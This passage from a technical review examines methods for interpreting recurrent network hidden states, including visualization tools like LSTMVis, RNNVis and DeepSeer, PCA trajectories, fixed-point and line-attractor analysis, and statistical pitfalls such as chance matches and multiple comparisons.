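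However, the pictures show little about long-distance structure. The phrases are only a few words long, and a network could separate them without representing phrases. A noun phrase typically contains articles, adjectives and nouns, while a verb phrase contains verbs and auxiliaries, so units that responded only to the latest word's part of speech would give different patterns for the two. A tougher test would compare the states after the same word in different structures, such as "increase" in "the increase" and "will increase". Strobelt and colleagues also report the plot without a score for how well the groups separate, so the result can't be compared numerically with a simpler explanation.

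The third example used 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. An LSTM learned to predict the next chord, and some single units activated at the start of a common progression and stayed active until the harmony resolved. One followed the progression I–V–vi–IV, which Strobelt and colleagues call the "Don't Stop Believing" progression. The units stayed active for different numbers of chords in different songs. They seem to have stored information until a later event, as a bracket cell must, but over a few chords rather than hundreds of characters. Pop songs also repeat their progressions many times, so the network could use the previous repetition as well as the start of the current one.

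The chord units were unusually easy to interpret. Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning in text, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They suggest that single units become more meaningful when the data has more regular long-term structure. Three data sets with three different networks aren't enough to establish this, but the exceptions in text are consistent with it, since quotations and brackets are among the most regular long-distance patterns in text.

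A researcher later used the program outside language, on a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. One layer used very few of its units, and another showed artefacts from a badly aligned component of the network. Both observations helped the researcher plan further experiments. In this kind of debugging, it is enough to see that a unit's activation never changes, without deciding what the unit means.

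Strobelt and colleagues report that projections of all the hidden states revealed little on large data sets, and that the program's line plot becomes hard to read with more than about 500 units, a limit their own Penn Treebank network exceeded. They write of the noun and verb phrases that "the tool itself cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis". They offer the tool as a source of clues for further analysis, such as their PCA plot.

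### RNNVis and the average effect of a word

A year later, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced RNNVis in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The tool starts from a word instead of a phrase. They had found that almost every word changes almost every unit, and that one unit may respond to many words. They doubted that anyone could make sense of hundreds of lines at once, so they summarised each unit by the words that change it most.

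Their measure is the expected response. For unit $i$ and word $w$, the program finds every occurrence of $w$ in a body of text and averages the change in the unit as the network reads it:

$$\hat s_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t\,:\,x_t = w}\left(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\right)$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of occurrences. For an LSTM, Ming and colleagues use the change in the cell state because that state is the longer-lasting memory. They then describe each unit by listing the words with the largest responses, whether positive or negative. Unlike the selection rule in LSTMVis, this measure gives falling values the same weight as rising ones.

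They justify measuring changes by a simple identity. If the hidden state starts at zero, its final value is the sum of all its changes. A classifier that reads the final state gives class $k$ a score $u_k^\top h_T$ and exponentiates it, and

$$\exp(u_k^\top h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\!\big(u_k^\top (h_t - h_{t-1})\big)$$

so each word contributes one factor to the score. The factor still depends on everything before the word, because the same word can change the state differently in different contexts. The average removes that dependence.

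Ming and colleagues then co-cluster the units and words. They link every unit to every word and weight each link by the unit's expected response to that word. An algorithm groups the units and words at the same time, pairing each group of units with a group of words it responds to. The display shows the groups of units as blocks of small squares, which they call memory chips, and the groups of words as word clouds. It can handle up to 20 groups and 2,000 units.

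For an LSTM with two layers of 200 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, one word cloud consisted of prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another of modal verbs such as "would" and "could". The network had learned to treat words with similar grammatical roles alike without being trained to label them. Units 48 and 123 both responded to "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs, so a search for high activations in LSTMVis might have found only one of them.

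These results average each word's effect over its contexts, which hides the context that matters for agreement. Suppose a unit stores whether the subject is singular or plural. It rises by 0.8 at "keys" when "keys" is the subject and doesn't change when "keys" is not, as in "the man with the keys". If the two cases are equally common, the expected response is 0.4. A unit that rises by 0.4 at every "keys" has the same expected response but doesn't tell subjects from other nouns. RNNVis can also display the spread of the individual responses, which would distinguish the two units, but the clusters and word clouds use only the average.

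An example from Ming and colleagues shows how much context can affect a network's response to a word. In a network trained to classify restaurant reviews, they compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in the opposite order. At "though", one group of units moved much more towards the negative side in the first sentence, where the preceding text was positive. They found this by following the groups through each sentence, and the average response to "though" would not have revealed it.

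Ming and colleagues also used the program to compare architectures. With 600 units per layer, the plain RNN changed its state much more at each word than the LSTM did. They suggest that the LSTM's smaller updates may help it remember for longer. That fits the role of the forget gate. But small updates alone don't show that a network remembers anything useful, since a network that ignored its input would also make small updates.

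Their explanation for the GRU is weaker. They found that the spread of its responses was closer to the LSTM's than to the plain RNN's, and proposed this as a reason GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. But their own GRU performed almost like the plain RNN, with a test perplexity of 116.4 against 119.9, while the LSTM's was 93.5 (lower is better). The spread seen in the plots therefore did not account for how well these networks predicted text.

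The restaurant reviews produced a more convincing result. The network was a GRU with 50 units, trained on 20,000 reviews, and the display showed a positive and a negative word cloud. Common negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative cloud, so the expert using the program suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well. The team checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

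### What later tools added

Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, observe that many tools of this kind share a template. A panel for choosing a sentence sits next to a view of activations or word clusters, and a grid highlights the important words. They also point out that the tools rarely show the model's training text. That text would often be useful, because a list of matches can't show whether the network learned a general rule or was trained many times on nearly the same passage.

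Later tools mostly differed in what they showed the viewer instead of raw activations. In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) translate each internal vector into a list of likely next words. To do this, they train a separate linear classifier for every kind of vector in a two-layer LSTM, including the cell states and the intermediate results of the gates. They colour each list by the part of speech of its words, so a viewer can see the step inside the network where the prediction changes from a noun to a verb.

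The translation worked well for the output of the last layer, with a test perplexity of 70 compared with 66.5 for the model itself. For the cell state of the same layer, the perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher than for the other vectors. Sawatzky and colleagues explain that the cell state carries information for later use, which affects the next word only after the output gate has filtered it. This is plausible, and a useful warning against reading cell states as current predictions. But the perplexity is so high that a poorly fitted classifier may be part of the cause. The vocabulary had 14,787 words, so a classifier that gave every word the same probability would have a perplexity of 14,787, and one that does about as badly or worse has probably failed to fit the data.

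*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* describes a 2021 system that computes what a text classifier would predict if the text ended at the current word. It colours each word by that prediction and plots the hidden states as points on a two-dimensional map. On film reviews, this exposed unwanted behaviour in one LSTM, whose prediction switched to strongly positive at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although nothing earlier in the review had been positive. The system also displays the true distances between successive hidden states, because the lines connecting them on the map can misrepresent those distances. In one review, a smaller change had a longer line than a larger change.

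*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaces a network's hidden states with a diagram of a few dozen states. The program collects the hidden-state vectors from the training texts, reduces their dimensions with PCA and groups them into clusters. Each cluster becomes a circle in the diagram, labelled with the words and phrases that typically lead to it, and arrows show how often the network moves from one cluster to another. For the networks in their user study, Wang and colleagues reduced 256 units to 40 states. Predictions made from the diagram alone agreed with the original network's on 85% to 99% of test texts, depending on the task.

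LSTMVis and RNNVis offer no comparable check on how much their displays leave out. That check was done on text classification, though, where a state such as "probably about sport" may be all the network needs. A language model that tracks brackets would need a separate state for every combination of open brackets, so forty states would soon be too few. Even a high score would not show that the diagram tracks brackets correctly, because most texts contain few deeply nested brackets, and a diagram that got all of those wrong could still agree with the network nearly everywhere.

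### Interest, opinion and correct hypotheses

The evaluation of LSTMVis consists of case studies and usage data. In its first week, the website had about 5,600 visitors, about half of them from social media, where Strobelt and colleagues had advertised it. After 300 days it had about 19,500 page views. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those kept to the data sets from the introductory video. Around 400 programmers had bookmarked the project on GitHub, and more than 95 had made their own copy. Other researchers used the program to study business processes and vague language in privacy policies.

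Strobelt and colleagues take these figures as evidence of reasonable interest in a specialised tool, which is fair. But most visitors didn't get far enough with the tool to draw a conclusion about a network, and the figures don't show whether those who did were right.

Ming and colleagues asked experts for their opinions of RNNVis. The two experts in their case studies were also co-authors of the paper, so their success shows what the program's developers can do with it. Four others, two published machine-learning researchers and two graduate students, had a guided introduction and then explored the restaurant-review networks from before and after the balancing. All four correctly guessed which network performed better, but they judged only one pair of networks, and all four would have been right by chance one time in sixteen. They praised the program, though one at first mistook the blocks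 of units for layers of the network.

The 2019 and 2021 systems come with demonstrations by their developers. Sawatzky and colleagues also measured their classifiers' accuracy, but neither team tested whether its tool helps other people understand a network.

DeepSeer is the only one of these five projects that included a controlled comparison measuring whether people reached correct conclusions. Wang and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students and gave half of them DeepSeer and half LIME, a widely used program that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. The participants studied a trained network for half an hour and wrote down what they had learned. They then had ten minutes to explain five of the network's mistakes.

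| | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights, all participants together | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations per participant, out of 5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per participant | 0.9 | 3.5 |

These differences are large. The DeepSeer group took no longer than the LIME group, but found the work more mentally demanding. Five people in the DeepSeer group, compared with two in the LIME group, noticed that the network tended to forget earlier words and suggested adding an attention mechanism. One described a sports article that the network classified correctly when it reached "football", but switched to world news at "UK" and kept that label. LIME scores words separately, so it can't easily reveal a mistake that depends on their order.

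However, the scoring probably favoured DeepSeer. Two of the researchers decided what had caused each of the five mistakes by inspecting the hidden states and the training data. DeepSeer displays both, while LIME does not show the hidden states. The researchers did not change the hidden states to test whether the supposed cause produced the mistake. A participant could therefore have received full marks for repeating a plausible but wrong explanation from the diagram, if the researchers had accepted the same explanation.

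Wang and colleagues tried several times to run LSTMVis and RNNVis on their networks, but could not because both tools depended on outdated software. They instead compared DeepSeer with a general-purpose program that was not designed for recurrent networks. Their study also does not show whether the difference in results came from the diagram or from the simpler display of the prediction after each word, which all 14 DeepSeer users found useful. They suggest that future studies test this by switching off single features.

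A better test for long-distance structure would use networks whose rules are known. Researchers could build one network that counts brackets and another that handles each depth as a separate case, then ask participants to tell them apart. The researchers could then score the answers without relying on anyone's reading of the hidden states.

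## Plotting trajectories and locating fixed points

Coloured texts and word lists describe single units or groups of units. If a network spreads grammatical number over all its units and each changes only slightly, none will stand out. Trajectory plots avoid this problem by using the whole hidden state. The researcher reduces each state to a point in two or three dimensions and joins the points in the order the network read the words.

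### Principal component analysis

The standard way to choose the dimensions is PCA, which Strobelt and colleagues used for their plot of noun and verb phrases. With the weights fixed, the researcher runs the network over many sentences, saves the hidden state after every token, and computes the covariance matrix of the $N$ saved states:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_n-\bar h)(h_n-\bar h)^\top$$

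Here $\bar h$ is the average state. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the states along its component. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. A state's coordinate on component $k$ is $v_k^\top(h_t-\bar h)$, where $v_k$ is the eigenvector scaled to length 1, so every coordinate is a weighted sum of the units.

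If two units each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 9, for the direction in which the units rise together, and 1, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Recording only each state's position along the first direction therefore keeps 90% of the variance.

PCA uses no grammatical labels, so if a component separates singular from plural subjects, the labels can't be the cause. But the researcher still chooses which components to plot, and a direction with large variance isn't necessarily important for the network's predictions. A difference too small to appear in the first few components could determine whether the network predicts "is" or "are".

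### Elman's sentences

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman used PCA to trace a network's hidden states as it processed sentences with embedded clauses. He had previously grouped hidden states by similarity in tree diagrams, which don't show how one state leads to the next.

His plain recurrent network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word of artificial sentences. The vocabulary had 23 items, including "boy", "boys", "chase", "chases", "who" and a full stop. Each word was a vector with a single 1, so nothing in the input marked "boy" and "boys" as related or "chases" as a verb. Verbs agreed with their subjects and differed in whether they required, allowed or excluded an object. Any noun could take a relative clause, which could contain another noun with its own relative clause, as in "boys who girls who dogs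 chase see hear".

In pilot work, the network failed to learn the task when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, with five passes through each set. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero to 25%, 50% and then 75%. On new sentences, the error between the network's outputs and the actual next-word probabilities was 0.177, compared with 1.92 for a network that activated every word equally. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", although "Mary" was nearer. Elman shows predictions for single sentences, which he calls representative, but gives no overall accuracy for agreement.

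To find out how the network remembered the subject's number, he compared the paths of two sentences that it had not seen in training:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

He plotted the second principal component against position in the sentence. The two paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through "who boys chase", and came together after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. The comparison is well designed because the three middle words are the same in both sentences, so any difference between the states there must come from the first word.

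However, the plot compares only one pair of nouns, so it doesn't establish that the second component represents number. The component might only distinguish the word "boy" from the word "boys". If it represents number, "girl" and "dog" should follow the path of "boy", and "girls" and "dogs" should follow the path of "boys".

Elman also found that subject nouns and object nouns occupied different regions of a plot of the first and third components, where verbs were arranged by whether they took an object. The first and eleventh components together reflected embedding. A simple sentence such as "boy chases boy" traced a basic shape, and a relative clause traced a similar shape shifted left and slightly down, closer to the noun that the clause modified. A second relative clause inside the first was shifted again.

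The 70 components form 2,415 possible pairs, and Elman chose this pair after looking at the paths. He reports that the pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes a coincidence less likely, but he doesn't measure how consistent it was.

The shift might also reflect how many words the network had read. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", depth and word count rise together, so either could explain the shift. "Boy who chases boy chases boy" is more informative because the main verb comes after the relative clause. The main clause's trajectory kept roughly its usual shape despite this interruption, which suggests that the network tracked clauses.

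The pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding. This was more harmful in sentences such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", where the network has to return to each earlier subject, than in sentences where every clause ends before the next begins. Elman attributes the limit to the precision of the states, which depends partly on the number of units.

Elman also noticed that the network kept successive relative clauses apart even where the task didn't require it. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) found a related effect in the same type of network. When two different sequences contained the same embedded string, the network went through similar states in both, shifted slightly according to what had come before. This "shading", as they call it, could carry early information across the embedded string. Elman's two paths through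 "who boys chase" fit this description. But these networks also retain distinctions they don't need, so a gap between two paths doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose a verb.

### Fixed points and memory length

A path shows only where the state went on the plotted sentences. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to work out how a network's state would move from nearby points. They start from fixed points, which are states that don't change while the input is held constant. Near a fixed point, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one, which is much easier to analyse.

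Sussillo and Barak describe networks that run in continuous time, but the method also works for networks that update once per token. With the input $x$ held constant, the researcher searches for a state $h$ that minimises

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h,x)-h\rVert^2$$

The difference inside the bars is the step the network would take from $h$. If $q$ is zero, $h$ is a fixed point. If $q$ is very small, $h$ is a slow point, where the state moves so little per token that it may count as fixed over the length of a text. The search starts from many states that the network visits during normal operation, because different starting points can lead to different minima.

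Running the network under constant input until its hidden state stops changing is simpler, but it finds only stable fixed points. It misses saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it in one or a few. Saddles matter because they often lie on the boundary between two stable states.

Once the search has found a fixed point $h^*$, the researcher computes the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $h$ at that point. For small deviations,

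$$h_{t+1}-h^* \approx J\,(h_t-h^*)$$

Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each token multiplies the deviation by $\lambda$. After $k$ tokens its size has changed by a factor of $|\lambda|^k$. Setting this equal to $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant for a stable direction:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

After $\tau$ tokens, 37% of the deviation remains. $\tau$ is about 9.5 tokens for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and about 200 for 0.995.

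| Size of eigenvalue | Time constant (tokens) | Left after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 199.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |

The values for 0.9 and 0.99 are the same as those for an LSTM cell with a constant forget gate. Eigenvalues are more general than forget gate values because they reflect the connections between units and exist even for a plain RNN, which has no forget gate. They give a common measure of memory across designs.

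A short time constant doesn't always mean a short memory, because it measures only how long a small deviation from one fixed point lasts. A network can also store information in which fixed point it settles near. For example, a one-unit network with no input that updates by $h_{t+1}=\tanh(2h_t)$ has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones at about +0.96 and −0.96. The eigenvalue at the stable points is about 0.17, so small deviations from them shrink about sixfold at each step. But the state never changes sign, so it indicates indefinitely whether it started above or below zero.

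Sussillo and Barak found this second kind of memory in a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input while ignoring the other two inputs. From 600 starting points, their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three signs. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function, and the rest were saddles with one unstable direction. As they gradually increased the strength of an input pulse, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other stable state. This supported their view that the saddles governed the switching.

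Subject-verb agreement could work in a similar way, with one stable state for singular and another for plural, provided that later nouns didn't cause a switch. Elman's paths are compatible with that mechanism, but also with a slowly fading memory. Only three words separated his noun and verb, and even with an eigenvalue of 0.7, about a third of the difference between the singular and plural states would remain by then. Longer relative clauses would help distinguish these explanations.

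Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses it received. It stored them on a plane of slow points. To test this account, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network at each moment with its linear approximation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The replacement stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but it was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into the position for the older value, with an error of 0.074. The plot of the plane could not have shown this difference.

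They made these tasks simple on purpose, and left open whether the method would help with harder ones.

### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain RNNs and a simpler gated design called the update gate RNN to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and analysed the best-performing network for each combination of architecture and dataset.

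For the LSTM trained on Yelp, the first two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. An untrained LSTM that read the same reviews spread its states over many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training and not from the architecture or the reviews alone. The states of untrained networks can still form clusters.

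In the plot, the state started near the middle and moved towards one end on words such as "amazing" and towards the other on words such as "horrible". Neutral words hardly moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues proposed that the network was using a line attractor, a row of fixed points at any of which the state can rest. The state's position on the line would then be a running total of the positive and negative evidence.

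When the network started from a state typical of the test reviews and received a zero vector in place of the word input, its hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve roughly parallel to the direction the classifier uses to separate positive from negative reviews.

The eigenvalues fit the proposal too. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the rest decayed faster. After about 175 words, the length of an average Yelp review, 84% of a word's effect remains along a direction with a time constant of 1,000, and 17% along one with a time constant of 100.

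The linear approximation also describes how a single word enters this memory. If the network reads word $x$ when $k$ tokens remain, the word's effect on the final state is approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x\big)$$

The matrix $J_{\text{inp}}$ contains the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the input, so $J_{\text{inp}}x$ is the immediate change that a word makes to the state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures the part of this change that is multiplied by $\lambda_a at each later step, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction of that part in state space. For the part that decays most slowly, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that positive and negative words produced changes of opposite sign and neutral words produced changes near zero. The right eigenvector for this part was much more closely aligned with the line of fixed points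 than random directions were. Because its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is close to 1, a word near the beginning affects the final state along this direction almost as much as one near the end.

The linear approximation reproduced a single step of the LSTM with an error of about 10% of the length of the state vector. This error is hard to judge without a baseline, because if one word typically moves the state by 10% of its length, predicting no movement would do equally well. Over many steps the errors accumulated until the approximation's path diverged from the LSTM's, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The line attractor therefore describes well what the network stores, but the linear equations can't replace the network.

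A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the task doesn't seem to need much nonlinearity. The accuracies below also suggest this. The first row is for a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.4 | 88.5 | 79.7 |
| Plain RNN | 93.0 | 87.1 | 78.1 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.7 | 88.0 | 77.7 |
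| GRU | 95.8 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| LSTM | 95.1 | 86.9 | 80.1 |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp, where they may have used word order in phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues accept that adding up positive and negative words can't explain such phrases. In a follow-up study, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that these networks handle "not good" by moving into additional dimensions when they reach "not".

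Nearly all the networks had a line attractor, although the plain RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues see this similarity as a hint of a universal mechanism. But it is weak evidence about the architectures' inductive bias, because networks with quite different biases could all learn to count words if that is enough for the task.

### More classes

In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken and colleagues extended the analysis to other classification tasks and found that the training data largely determine the shape of the memory. They began with an artificial language with one "evidence" word per class and one neutral word. The correct class was the one whose evidence word occurred most often. With three classes, more than 97% of the variance in the hidden states lay in two dimensions, and the states filled a triangle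 with one corner per class. GRUs trained to sort news articles into three topics produced a less regular triangle, in which "football" moved the state towards the sport corner.

Two dimensions are enough for three classes, although the researchers had expected three. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and $N$ scores have $N-1$ independent differences. On artificial data with up to ten classes, $N-1$ dimensions held more than 95% of the variance.

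The hidden states formed other shapes on other tasks. In networks that predicted a review's rating from one to five stars, they formed a plane, with one direction for roughly how positive the words were and another for how strong they were. In a network that decided separately whether a text expressed admiration and whether it expressed approval, they formed a square, because the two decisions are independent.

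Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions without looking at a network. They counted how often each word occurred in each class and measured how many dimensions the table of counts needed. The table for news articles with three topics needed two, as did the networks. A stronger penalty on large weights during training could also reduce the number of dimensions. Since both the data and the training method affect the shape of the states, that shape isn't direct evidence of what an architecture favours.

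### What carries over to next-word prediction

All the networks with line attractors and triangles were classifiers. They gave one answer at the end of a text and were trained to remember whatever that answer required. A language model has to predict after every token, and most of its predictions depend heavily on the last few words. In the released review model with the sentiment neuron, for example, Donnelly and Roegiest could spoil the classification of short reviews by adding one word at the end. That word should have had only a small effect if the model kept a running total that weighted all words equally.

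A running total could still be part of a language model's memory. A line attractor could track one kind of bracket if each opening bracket moved the state one step along the line and each closing bracket moved it back, though some networks count by oscillating instead. With two kinds of bracket, a running total would fail because it doesn't record the order in which they opened. Aitken and colleagues write that pure integration can't solve language modelling or translation, though it may be a useful component.

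The number of dimensions doesn't carry over directly either. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the $N-1$ rule would give 9,999 dimensions, far more than the few hundred units of a typical early LSTM. The rule describes tasks where evidence for each class accumulates separately throughout a text, and evidence for the next word doesn't accumulate this way.

The method carries over more easily, but the choice of constant input is harder to justify. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results with the average word vector as with zero, as expected, since the two were nearly equal. In a language model, a closing quotation mark may shut a forget gate that other tokens leave open. An eigenvalue computed at zero input would then give the memory length inside the quotation but not show when the memory ends. To study long-distance structure, researchers would also need to repeat the analysis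 using the tokens that open and close a dependency as input.

### Trajectories in large language models

*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory in a transformer. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state in one layer as the model generates text, and a vertical one follows a single token's hidden state through the layers. Neither fits the original method well. A vertical trajectory does not repeat a single function $F$, because each layer has its own weights. In a horizontal trajectory, the next state depends on the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens as well as the current state.

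These trajectories also need more dimensions. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) collected about 9,800 of them from eight language models working through questions, with one state per sentence. Forty principal components captured about half of the variance, whereas two or three captured about 90% in the sentiment classifier. A two-dimensional plot therefore leaves out most of the variation. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating all its measures in the full space and using projections only for display. But it averages the states of all the tokens in a prompt, which would make it hard to see whether a bracket was open at a particular point.

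*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) tests whether the movement in such a plot depends on the state. For each of 25,268 tokens, the study averaged the hidden state over all occurrences at 13 depths of a model, giving 13 points with 768 coordinates each. It reduced these to 16 principal components and fitted three models of the movement from one depth to the next. It used fixed Gaussian distributions, which ignore the current state, as controls. Without them, a plot full of arrows might reflect only an average step plus noise. The study concludes that the movement is nonlinear and doesn't simply follow a slope set by how densely the states are packed.

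Its noise measurements show that a strange path for a rare word may be mostly sampling error. For a token that occurred five times, the error in its average position was 40% of the typical distance between two different tokens. The error fell to 21% for tokens with 10 to 100 occurrences and to 2% for tokens with more than 1,000 occurrences. Averaging over occurrences also removes context, so "keys" has the same path whether or not it is the subject of the sentence.

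*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) compares trajectories with human reading. It extrapolates the recent path of the hidden state and measures how far the next word pushes the state off it. Words that caused a larger departure were harder for people to process, even after allowing for surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability. Words such as "and" and "that" were common among the predictable words that still turned the path sharply. The study suggests this is because they open a new phrase or clause, much as "who" shifted the path in Elman's network. These results are good evidence that the turns reflect something about language, but we can't tell from human reading whether the model itself uses them.

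Gurnee and colleagues tested the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku more directly, by changing the count in the model's vectors, which altered its line breaks. They also explain that the final decision is easy because the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. If we plot the space left on the horizontal axis and the word's length on the vertical one, a straight diagonal line separates the words that fit, below it, from those that don't, above it. In the "aluminum" example, 8 characters are left and the word takes 9 with its space, so the point lies just above the diagonal and the model should predict a newline.

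## How plots of hidden states can mislead

A pattern in a plot of hidden states can mislead a researcher in three ways. It may be a coincidence, since there are hundreds of units to search across millions of positions in a corpus. The method that reduced the states to two dimensions may have created it. Or the pattern may be real but hold only for the kind of text the researcher inspected.

### Chance matches

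The search in LSTMVis looks for units that are on throughout a phrase and, if the user wants, off on either side. For a phrase of three words, the pattern is off-on-on-on-off. Take a layer of 650 units, the size that Strobelt and colleagues used for the Penn Treebank, and assume that each unit is on for 10% of words. If a unit's activity at one word had no bearing on its activity at the next, the probability that a given unit fits the pattern at a given place would be

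$$0.9 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.00081$$

With 650 units, an average of 0.53 units would fit per place. If the units were also independent, a user who marked three words at random would find at least one fitting unit about 41% of the time.

Real units don't start afresh at every word. Suppose that an active unit stays on at the next word with probability 0.8. For the unit to be on for 10% of words overall, an inactive one must then switch on with probability 0.022. The chance of the pattern becomes

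$$0.9 \times 0.022 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \approx 0.00256$$

which gives about 1.7 fitting units per place, and at least one at 81% of places.

Persistence matters even more for longer phrases. For a ten-word phrase, the first calculation gives about one fitting unit per 19 million places, and the second gives about one per three places. In a network with slow units, a unit that stays on through a long phrase and switches off at the end may do so by coincidence.

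The list of matches doesn't establish whether the selected units are related to the text. Suppose the user's phrase has selected two units that have nothing to do with the text. Among a million positions, each unit fits the pattern by chance in about 2,560 three-word passages, and both fit in about seven. The program puts those seven at the top and fills the other 43 rows from the roughly 5,100 passages where only one unit fits. Every row then shows at least half of the pattern, because the program chose rows that fit it.

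In a real network, the 50 passages will usually also have similar wording, because the hidden state depends heavily on the last few words. A fair test would therefore compare the share of noun phrases in the list with the share among passages of the same length that end in the same words. The researcher could also repeat the search with randomly chosen units and check whether those lists look just as uniform.

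Choosing which unit to plot after looking at all of them also makes a plot more likely to mislead. If a researcher tests all 650 units for a difference between quoted and unquoted text, and accepts any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, about 32 units will pass even if none of them tracks quotations.

### How often visual discoveries are false

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured this kind of error in people who explored ordinary tables of data with a charting program. Over 60% of the insights participants reported were false.

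The researchers could score the insights because they had generated the data themselves. *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of lecture slides on the study by Garg and Wang (2022), describes two tables, one about sleep with 10 columns and 5 real relationships, and one about shopping with 12 columns and 6 real relationships. The remaining values were independent random numbers. The researchers tested claims about averages, spreads or rankings on 100 million records generated from the same model as the tables. Participants thought aloud while exploring the data and wrote down an average of 5.5 insights each. The researchers used video and eye tracking to reconstruct another 22 comparisons per person that participants had looked at but not reported.

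Most of the errors were claims of a difference or relationship that didn't exist. Zgraggen and colleagues then put the reported insights through a statistical test at the 5% level, in three versions, and calculated what share of the surviving insights was false:

| Test applied to the insights | False among those that passed |
|---|---|
| Same data, no correction | 11% |
| New data from the same source | 4.6% |
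| Same data, corrected for every comparison, reported or not | 6% |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for multiple comparisons. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$ results, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th probability is at most $0.05\,k/m$. With 28 comparisons, if only one result is accepted, its probability must be below 0.0018. Unreported comparisons count towards the 28 because a participant who looks at 28 charts and writes down the five most striking has had 28 chances to be misled.

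The 60% figure is specific to these tables. Ten columns form 45 pairs, and the researchers had built in only five relationships, so someone picking pairs at random would have been wrong far more often than the participants were. A network may contain more or less real structure than that. The remedies are safer to generalize. A researcher can choose a unit on one half of a corpus and test it on the other half, or have the program log every phrase, threshold and layer the user tries and correct for all of them. In *Odds and insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) found that some displays of uncertainty also led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

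### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

A reader may see that two trajectories "come together" without knowing what number would measure this. In 2009, Buja and colleagues proposed a test for such cases in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. The test is modelled on a police lineup. A computer generates decoy plots on the assumption that the supposed pattern doesn't exist, and a viewer who hasn't seen the data tries to pick out the real plot from the lineup. With 19 decoys, a viewer who can see no difference will be right 5% of the time.

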